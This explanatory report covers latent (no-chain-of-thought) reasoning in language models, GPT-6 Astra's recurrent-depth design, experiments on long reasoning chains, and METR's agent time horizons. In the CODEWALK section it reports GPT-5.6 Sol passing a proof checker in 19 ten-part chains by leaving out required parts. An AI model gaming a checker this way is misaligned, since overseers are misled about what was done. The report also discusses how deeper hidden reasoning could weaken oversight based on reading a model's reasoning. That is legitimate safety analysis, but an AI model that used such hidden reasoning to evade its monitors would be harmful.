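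Shortcuts can make a model look better at reasoning without written steps than it is. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "the United States" because the actress is American, without working out that the year was 1984. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this problem by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts that no existing text could connect. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one of the two was real. The failures may be partly due to how the models learned the invented facts, since models seem to be much worse at combining facts learned in a short extra round of training than facts learned in their main training.

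Greenblatt went back to real facts and chained them in unlikely ways. One question asks for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Each type of question has many possible answers, so a model that always guessed the most common one would score below 5%. Greenblatt also left out phrases such as "the 17th US president", which is so common that a model may treat it as another name for Andrew Johnson.

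### Two, three and four hops before Astra

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance. Models did better when the facts didn't depend on one another, for example when they had to add up the ages at which several people died. A model can recall those ages in parallel, so the sum needs fewer serial steps than a chain with the same number of facts.

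Models also did better when they didn't have to recall facts. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table of all the possible answers for each hop. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model got every two-hop and three-hop question right, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Retrieving facts from the weights therefore seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that future models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. The harder of his two test questions asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, because 76 + 6 = 82. By January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro could answer the question correctly 80% of the time with filler text, but Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 attempts.

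### How filler text helps

Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler after each question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. The model processes each position using only the text up to that point, so its processing of a question's first words can't depend on how the question ends. When it processes the filler or a second copy of the question, it can use the whole question.

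Filler tokens resemble the blank tokens in the padding theorems, which add room for parallel work but no serial steps. They still help with a chain of look-ups, possibly because the model recalls several candidate answers to the second look-up before it knows which one it needs. For example, one position could recall Tesla's age at death while others recall the elements with atomic numbers 80 to 90. The two slow recalls would then happen in parallel, and a later layer would only have to pick the element that matches the age.

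Filler also helps Astra on some tasks. In the September tests, adding 500 numbers after each question raised its score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%, and 1,000 numbers gave no further gain. But on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, adding just ten numbers lowered its score by 14 points.

### The no-CoT time horizon

Counting hops works only for questions that consist of hops. *Think Fast* (2026) covers many other kinds of task, so it measures time horizons instead. A model's no-CoT time horizon is its 50% time horizon when it must answer without a chain of thought.

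The *Think Fast* tasks that the testers used for Astra come from 31 benchmarks with short answers and 6 in which the model writes something longer. They include school exam questions, competition mathematics, chess puzzles, sudoku, coded messages, and records of AI agents in which the model has to spot sabotage. After a correction for lucky guesses, the method fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

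where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. *Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026 to project later horizons. Its median forecast was that they could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

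### Astra's results

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a run of the same tasks on 7 September 2026. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, but the size of the gain varied widely.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ups of up to 10 hops | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder abstract puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
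| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the testers gave Astra a different instruction and took one answer per question instead of eight. They doubt either change matters much, and neither could plausibly explain gains of 50 or 60 points.

The tests could no longer measure Astra's horizon because it scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks and the suite had too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. The fitted curve was therefore almost flat, with b = 0.28 and a horizon of 2.5 hours on the short-answer tasks. It implies that Astra would get about 27% of 96-hour tasks right without written reasoning, which is hard to believe.

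To lower the curve, the testers added ten invented benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This cut the estimate to 18.7 minutes, with a 95% interval of about 8 minutes to an hour. Their own best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

Readers objected that nothing in the data supports the zeros. Astra's success rate falls so slowly with task length that it might get half the questions right on real benchmarks of two to four hours. One reader preferred to conclude that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that if it did, it would probably be above 8 minutes. The testers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter tasks, such as sudoku and KenKen, so it would surely fail on some long ones. Adding even one invented benchmark of 32-hour tasks lowers their median estimate from 7.2 hours to 1.6.

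The objection seems right about the upper end of the range, which depends on how many zeros one adds and at what lengths. The lower end is better supported, because dropping the saturated benchmarks still gives 9.2 minutes, even though dropping them probably biases the result downwards.

Astra's abilities are also uneven, which a single figure doesn't show. Its horizon on individual benchmarks ranges from about 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for one of the sabotage-spotting tasks. Even with the invented zeros, its 80% horizon is only 1.5 minutes, which is 0.08 times its 50% horizon. A constant hazard rate would give a ratio of 0.32. So the time a task takes a human is a poor guide to whether Astra can do it in one pass.

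The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured the horizon on competition mathematics alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the institute's results as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra's figure may be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training. The September run's median estimate for its own competition problems was similar, at 24 minutes (interval 17 to 41), but it could be inflated for the same reason.

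### Twenty-four new questions

Newly written questions partly guard against contamination. In September 2026, one researcher wrote 24 prompts, mostly multi-hop questions, and gave each to Astra and Sol at least 20 times without a chain of thought. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

One question asks for the surname of a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as a certain grain. That grain is used to brew the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on white. The steps go from the flag to Japan, sake, rice, Richard, and finally Feynman. Astra gave the right answer in all 20 attempts and Sol in one. Sol's low score suggests that a model rarely succeeds by just guessing a famous physicist.

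Another question has four versions, each adding one step to the start of the previous one. In the shortest, the model must identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The second version describes Belgrade as the national capital furthest down the Danube, the third also describes the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and the fourth also describes Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace.

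| Starting point | Steps to the answer | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% |

With only 20 to 50 attempts per version, the gap between 70% and 62% could be chance, but the fall from 62% to 20% is too large to be chance. Einstein's birthplace is very well known, and Astra almost certainly knows every fact in the longest version, so its failures probably come from the length of the chain.

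The researcher put Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The questions that Astra misses would probably take people who know the facts less than two minutes, far below the 30-minute horizon for mathematics. Both models also failed every attempt at a cipher in which each pair of letters stands for the letter halfway between them. The prompt gave one decoded example, and the model had to work out the rule and apply it to a new message.

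The results on ten-hop look-ups and five-hop recall need not conflict. Opus 4.5 likewise followed four hops through tables in the prompt but couldn't do so from memory. Look-ups in a prompt may also take fewer serial steps than they have hops. If the model first finds where every entry's successor leads, all at once, each entry then covers two hops. Repeating this covers four hops, then eight, so ten hops would take about four rounds.

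### Huginn and Ouro

Astra's results have drawn interest partly because the model reportedly uses recurrent depth. Two smaller models with published designs show how recurrent depth works.

Huginn, a research model from 2025 with 3.5 billion weights, has two opening layers, a block of four layers that it repeats, and two closing layers. On every loop, the block receives its previous output and the output of the opening layers, so the original input stays available. The developers varied the number of loops at random during training, averaging 32, so that users could choose the number after training. With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, and with 64 loops it passes through 260, although the model stores weights for only eight.

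Huginn's scores for choosing a sensible continuation of a text levelled off after about eight loops, while its scores on school mathematics and short programming problems continued to improve with more.

Ouro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, repeats its whole stack of layers. The version with 2.6 billion weights runs 48 layers four times, or 192 layers per token. A trained gate can select the output of an earlier loop, but the released software still runs all four loops.

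Loop counts haven't risen as models have grown. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) notes that Loopie, the largest published looped model at 20 billion weights, uses only two loops. In one set of smaller models, performance got worse somewhere between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, although a modified design trained stably with up to 12. Nobody has published a test of whether a much larger model would gain from dozens of loops.

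### What is known about Astra's design

The technology publication The Information reported Astra's use of recurrent depth shortly before the model's release. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, writes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues responded that the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. There is a separate dispute about whether that is enough for people who supervise models by reading their reasoning.

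OpenAI's most specific public statement is still Pachocki's figure for depth, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. It doesn't mention loops, and a model with additional ordinary layers would fit it equally well, because a 32-layer block that runs twice has the same depth as 64 layers that run once.

Outsiders have had to infer the rest. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops, assuming that one pass through its layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep. It also raises the possibility that OpenAI trained Astra to use many loops and has set the number low for now, in which case the company could easily increase the depth. Pachocki's statement doesn't rule this out.

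### Why Astra improved

The researcher who wrote the 24 questions suspects that looping is the main cause. Suppose an ordinary 60-layer model recalls facts about cities in layers 15 to 25. If it identifies the city in the question only at layer 40, the layers that could supply the next fact have already run. The model would need a second copy of that fact in a later layer. A 20-layer block that runs three times has the same depth, but it can use its stored facts on each loop, along with the results of the previous loop. The vectors that return to the start of the block also carry much more information than a written token.

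OpenAI attributes the change to general capability. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that better pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text, makes models much smarter even when they don't put their reasoning into words. Scores on two-hop questions give this some support, since they rose from 9.7% for GPT-4 to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro well before Astra. But better pretraining does not by itself explain how a model chains more look-ups in one pass. The change was also abrupt. No-CoT horizons had been doubling about once a year, but the institute's figure for mathematics rose more than eightfold from Sol to Astra.

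Contamination could explain some of the gain in mathematics. It is a poor explanation for the results on the newly written questions. Memorised answers would also not produce the steady decline from 100% to 20% as the airport question gets longer.

Looping and better pretraining may both have contributed. Separating their effects would require comparing Astra with a model that had the same training and depth but no loops, which only OpenAI can do.

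### Twice the depth, more than twice the hops

GPT-4 rarely managed two hops, while Astra can often manage four or five with at most about twice as many layers. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ, but it suggests that depth did not limit GPT-4. GPT-4 probably had enough layers for longer chains but never learned to perform them in training. If so, early failures at two hops came from a limit on learning and showed little about how much a network of that depth could do.

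Depth may still matter a good deal. Experiments with open models for *Think Fast* suggested that 1.3 times as many layers is enough to double the no-CoT time horizon, although the researchers have little confidence in the exact number. If the horizon grows as a fixed power of the number of layers, then

horizon ∝ (layers)^2.6,

because 1.3^2.6 is about 2. Doubling the layers would then multiply the horizon by about six, which is not far below the institute's increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes. This is only a plausibility check. Pachocki compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's and not with Sol's, and repeating the same layers probably adds less than new ones would.

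Theory gives no reason to expect hidden reasoning to grow only in proportion to depth. In the cup game, for example, each extra round of combining swaps in pairs doubles the number of swaps a network can follow. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who has asked experts in circuit complexity about the limits that depth places on reasoning. They told him that a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low.

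## Experiments on long chains of written steps

Experimenters test models that are allowed to write out their steps by making a task longer while keeping each step easy. Two early studies, from 2023 and 2025, found that accuracy fell to nearly zero on longer problems, and both suggested that transformers or reasoning models might face a fundamental limit. Later work has explained much of what they found in other ways.

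### Multiplication in 2023

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models on long multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two that are next to each other. They represented each solution as a graph whose nodes are intermediate results, such as digits or carries. This let them measure how many steps in a row a problem needs and find the steps where a model made mistakes.

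GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy on all three tasks fell towards zero as the problems grew. To test whether the models had simply been trained on too few examples, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed at larger ones, even when the training examples included full working. Two runs, which cost $50,000 and $40,000, continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, but this did not help.

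Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched patterns from training instead of learning the procedure. The models learned shortcuts, such as finding the last digit of a product from only the last digits of the two numbers. When GPT-3 got a new problem right, parts of the calculation had usually appeared in its training data. On four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size it had not trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers followed working with at least one mistake, so the written steps can't have fully determined those answers.

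They also offered a proof that errors make long chains fail. Let ε be the chance that a correct result leads to a wrong one at the next step, and c the chance that a wrong result leads back to a correct one. As the chain gets longer, the probability of a correct answer can't stay above

c / (c + ε).

If ε is 1% and c is 0.01%, this ceiling is about 1%. The proof assumes c is tiny because it includes only recoveries that happen by luck. A model that rereads its work and corrects mistakes has a larger c. If c is 9% and ε is still 1%, the ceiling rises to 90%.

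Dziri and colleagues noted that transformers can express solutions to all three tasks. GPT-3 therefore failed on larger numbers because it did not generalise to longer problems. The model had not been trained with reinforcement learning on long reasoning.

### Tower of Hanoi in 2025

Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer, so they seemed likely to do better. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested several of these models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The others involved swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying actors and their agents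 across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions of these models did at least as well as the reasoning versions and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight discs. Near that size, the models also started to write less reasoning, although most were far below their token limits. Even with the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same number of discs.

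### Which objections held up

The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected that the tests did not distinguish reasoning failures from output limits and that some of the puzzles had no solution, and both objections were partly right.

Listing the solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 13 discs takes about 82,000 tokens, at about ten tokens per move. Claude and DeepSeek could write only 64,000. Apple's revised paper drops every puzzle above 12 discs. But the models were already failing at eight discs, where the list takes only about 2,600 tokens, and their first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No model reached that limit, so token limits were not the main cause of the failures.

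*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three people. Apple had scored models on larger groups, which the revised paper leaves out. The revised paper still reports that most models failed with three or more pairs, although the puzzle with three pairs takes only 11 crossings to solve.

"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" also argued that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, and Apple's data support this. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong by about the fourth crossing in a river-crossing puzzle, which has a shorter solution. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few large river-crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.

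Another possible explanation is that small errors added up. To test whether random sampling of tokens was causing the mistakes, Apple made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token. R1 then solved none of the eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18.2% under random sampling. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but errors could still have accumulated, because a model's most likely token can also be wrong.

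The shape of the decline is also weak evidence, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves. A constant error rate of 0.5% per move would give the following results.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

When results are plotted against the number of discs, a constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse, although nothing about the model changes between seven discs and ten. But a constant error rate can't explain why Claude made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 discs and before move 50 with 12. Together with the shrinking amount of reasoning, this suggests that models handled the longest puzzles differently, perhaps by no longer working through them.

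Apple's main observation therefore holds for the models of early 2025, which could not reliably carry out a few hundred simple moves in one answer, even when given the procedure and plenty of room to write. This does not show that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier, and a later system completed more than a million Tower of Hanoi moves by splitting the task up.

### A task that needs no planning

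The models in Apple's tests usually began correctly and then made mistakes. Sinha and colleagues took this to mean that the models knew what to do but could not keep doing it, and they designed a task to measure execution alone. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. The model receives some of the words and has to keep a running total of their numbers. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) follow, the total becomes −39. The task supplies both the plan (the list of words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only has to look up numbers and add them.

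The researchers could lengthen the task by sending more messages (turns) or by putting more words in each turn. More turns give the model a longer history that contains its own earlier answers, and more words per turn require more steps within one answer. For the same total number of words, Qwen3 32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma 3 12B did best with either very short or very long ones.

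In the first experiment, each turn contained one word and the models answered without a chain of thought. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task requires no knowledge that a small model lacks.

The model made nearly no errors when the researchers tested it separately on looking up a word and adding two numbers. When it received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, its accuracy declined slowly. Most of the difficulty therefore came from updating the total while also looking up words.

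### Learning from its own mistakes, in the wrong direction

The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model properly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically lower the later scores. The decline could have come from the text getting longer or from the mistakes in it.

To separate the effect of length from self-conditioning, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a completely correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at turn 1, which shows the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors into a history of the same length, which shows self-conditioning. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, this further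 drop can't be due to harder runs already containing more mistakes.

Larger models performed better on long text. With a correct history, models of more than 200 billion weights, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors, so scale alone did not remove self-conditioning. A language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the same tendency lets models learn from examples in a prompt.

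Reasoning did remove the effect in Qwen3 models. With thinking turned on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely text. They may also have been less exposed to their mistakes, because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns and the models did not refer back to their previous answers.

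Other remedies had mixed results:

- Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, without the special training, left them vulnerable to self-conditioning.
- Showing a model only the most recent turns helped. This works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past, which is not true of most tasks.
- Telling models to recheck their totals helped Gemma 3 at first but filled its context window sooner. Qwen3's thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

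Self-conditioning begins only after a first error, and by then a run of the dictionary task has already failed. It matters more in agent work, where a model can often recover from a mistake if it notices it. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed agent runs and judged that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These are rough estimates, since an agent may repeat a useless action for other reasons.

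A model's ability to recover from errors is also partly separate from its ability to get far without help. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, had ten models extend a growing Python program and gave them one chance to fix the code whenever a test failed. GPT-5 completed the longest chains and recovered most often, but some smaller models recovered well without getting very far.

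### How many steps fit in one answer

In their last main experiment, Sinha and colleagues put all the words in one turn and looked for the longest list a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, no model managed more than six words. Reasoning models did far better. The last column below uses the constant-error formula to convert their results into error rates.

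| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied errors per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 5.2 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 19 |

All four models date from 2025, and the longest list is 18 times as long as the shortest. In a related test, spending the extra tokens on many short attempts and taking a majority vote brought only a small gain, so the benefit came from working through the steps in order.

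Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so a model could in principle learn to do it without written steps. The researchers therefore ran a second version of the experiment in which the models multiplied two-by-two matrices (tables of numbers), a task they expect to lie outside TC0. Without reasoning, the models could not multiply even two matrices. As with addition, reasoning let them handle much longer chains.

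### Gradual decline

Benchmarks from 2026 control chain length in more varied tasks, and accuracy on them falls in several ways. Small errors would produce a slow decline as they add up, but the size of the decline often suggests another cause.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, gave models a list of statements such as "a equals b" and "b equals c" and asked whether two of the variables were equal. The depth of a question is the smallest number of statements that connect the two variables. DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose about twentyfold, from 0.04% at depth 3 to 0.78% at depth 7. It would have only slightly more than doubled if each connecting statement had added the same small risk of error. A likely reason for the steeper rise is that the model has to find the connecting statements as well as follow them, and deeper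 questions give it more chances to choose the wrong ones.

In *CODEWALK*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) joined existing programming problems into larger ones. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model in their October test. They did not test GPT-6 Astra.

| Task for GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 part | 2 parts | 3 parts | 10 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging how a program's running time grows | 68.8% | 65.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
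| Deciding whether two programs are equivalent | 98.8% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Repairing bugs | 100% | 86.5% | 78.6% | Not tested |
| Completing proofs that a program is correct | 94.0% | 69.0% | 35.0% | 0% |

In the running-time task, each function passes its output to the next, so a mistake about the size of one output can make every later estimate wrong. The decline from 68.8% to 35.0% fits that explanation, but the longer problems also differ in more than length. Fang and colleagues discarded every chain whose answer was just the running time of its slowest function, which left only 3.6% of the ten-function chains they tried. The task also hardly tested long written reasoning, because the prompt asked for only the answer.

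For program equivalence, almost all of the decline came from programs that were equivalent. Sol recognised 97.7% of these when they had one part but only 45.8% when they had ten, whereas ten independent judgements at the one-part rate would all be correct 79% of the time. With ten parts, it still recognised 98.8% of the programs that differed. The decline therefore reflects a bias towards answering "different" as the programs got longer, rather than an accumulation of random errors.

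Bug repair shows most clearly that combining parts can create difficulties that none of them has alone. Sol fixed every bug it was given on its own, so adding up its separate error rates would predict no failures. It still failed some tasks that combined several bugs, including tasks where separate results showed it had fixed each bug alone. Fang and colleagues grouped bugs from the same file, so a fix for one could disturb the code around another. The agent also had to work out from a list of failing tests how many bugs there were.

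A model can also misunderstand a rule and apply the misunderstanding consistently. *CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) posed counting problems with one to four nested operations, such as choosing some items, choosing again from those and arranging the result. Accuracy fell as the number of nested operations rose, even for GPT-5.5. The researchers examined 208 of GPT-5.5's wrong answers from across the benchmark and found recurring misreadings and mistakes of principle. One recurring mistake was to treat items that must stay together as having only one internal order, although three such items can be arranged in six orders. Repeating the calculation would probably not catch this kind of error.

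### Running out of room

Some models fail because they never reach an answer. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 53.8% on the running time of single functions but only 3.8% on pairs. Guessing among the seven possible answers would have scored about 14%. In almost all of its failures on longer chains, the model reached the limit of 4,096 tokens or five minutes before giving an answer. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of whether it could have solved the problems with more time.

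Sol's failures on the proofs are also partly of this kind. The software allowed ten rounds of repair after a failed check, and every rejected proof of two or three parts had used all ten, so the scores might have been higher with more rounds. Sol also failed all 100 ten-part chains, but in 19 of them its code passed the checker by leaving out required parts. On three-part proofs, Sol scored 35.0%, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached 57.9%, although it had scored slightly lower than Sol on single functions.

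Zhou and colleagues also limited answers to 4,096 tokens, so part of the decline they found may be due to models reaching that limit. To separate this effect from reasoning failures, researchers need to report how many answers were incomplete and repeat the hardest problems with a higher limit.

### Sudden collapse

When accuracy drops from high to almost zero within a step or two, small errors can't explain the drop. The model probably lacks a procedure for the longer problem or has stopped using it.

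In the test with equal variables, DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning had an error rate of 4.4% when a statement linked the two variables directly, 58% when the link took two statements, and about 85% when it took three. The correct answer to all of these questions is yes, because a chain of statements connects the variables. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so V3.2 seems to have answered no whenever it could not find a direct statement.

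V3.2 made far fewer mistakes with reasoning turned on. On problems with 144 variables, its error rate at the hardest setting fell from more than 90% to about 1%. GPT-5-mini's error rate was also about 1%, and DeepSeek-R1's was about 3.4%. The collapse therefore reflected a limit on what V3.2 had learned to do without written steps.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper drop in accuracy on arithmetic. GPT-4o Mini solved every problem with up to four dependent steps and none with five or more, and no model tested could solve chains of 12. In another test, all seven models failed abruptly when the number of small products they had to add, such as 6 × 7 and 5 × 3, reached somewhere between 20 and 30. Patil and colleagues attribute this failure to a hard architectural limit, because it affected models with 8 billion and 235 billion weights alike. However, a feature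 shared by the tests, such as a limit on answer length, could produce the same pattern.

The paper is from 2026, but it tests older or smaller models, including GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, so its results don't describe frontier models.

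## How long a task AI agents can finish

The experiments on written steps lengthen one kind of task and keep the rest the same. Agents do more varied work, and their actions differ too much in size for a task's length to be measured by counting them. METR, a research nonprofit, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The length of task that leading models complete in half of their attempts has grown from a few minutes in 2023 to about a working week in 2026.

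### Tasks measured in human hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can finish. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

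METR fits the same kind of curve to each model's results as the testers of GPT-6 Astra used for answers without a chain of thought. If h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b).

Both horizons come from one fitted curve, so anything that flattens the curve lowers the 80% horizon relative to the 50% horizon.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run or how many steps it takes. According to METR, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

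METR also excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. It counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could share them. This only loosely resembles the distinction between total work and serial depth, because a person may spend half of an eight-hour task reading documentation that a model has already learned and can skip.

Task length in hours means the time a capable person new to the project, such as a freelancer, would need. Someone who works on it every day would need less time.

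### From four minutes to a working week

GPT-4, from 2023, has a time horizon of about four minutes. In early 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks and few of the rest were long. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 took eight hours or more. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

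METR published a new version on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The two figures fit the earlier measurements. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to about 46 hours, roughly a working week, when Astra came out in September.

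Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When they had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and neither of these judgment tasks has such a check. The number of steps is unlikely to explain the scoring result, because scoring an argument probably takes few steps.

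### How much the figures depend on the analysis

The human completion times are noisy. In an analysis from March 2026, METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. When times are noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, which inflates the 50% horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out no reduction at all or one as large as 60%.

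A few tasks can also change a model's measured horizon considerably. Without the tasks whose text and solutions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to a little over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of them involve.

Passing more tasks can lower a model's time horizon because of how the curve is fitted. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon rose from a little over one hour to more than two, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The fitted curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make it flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

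In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, from 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed more:

- Including the uncertainty widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the successful times, so it tends to underestimate tasks that many people give up on.
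- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress. The trend is therefore much more certain than any single horizon estimate. It could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the recorded times would then understate how much harder those tasks are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

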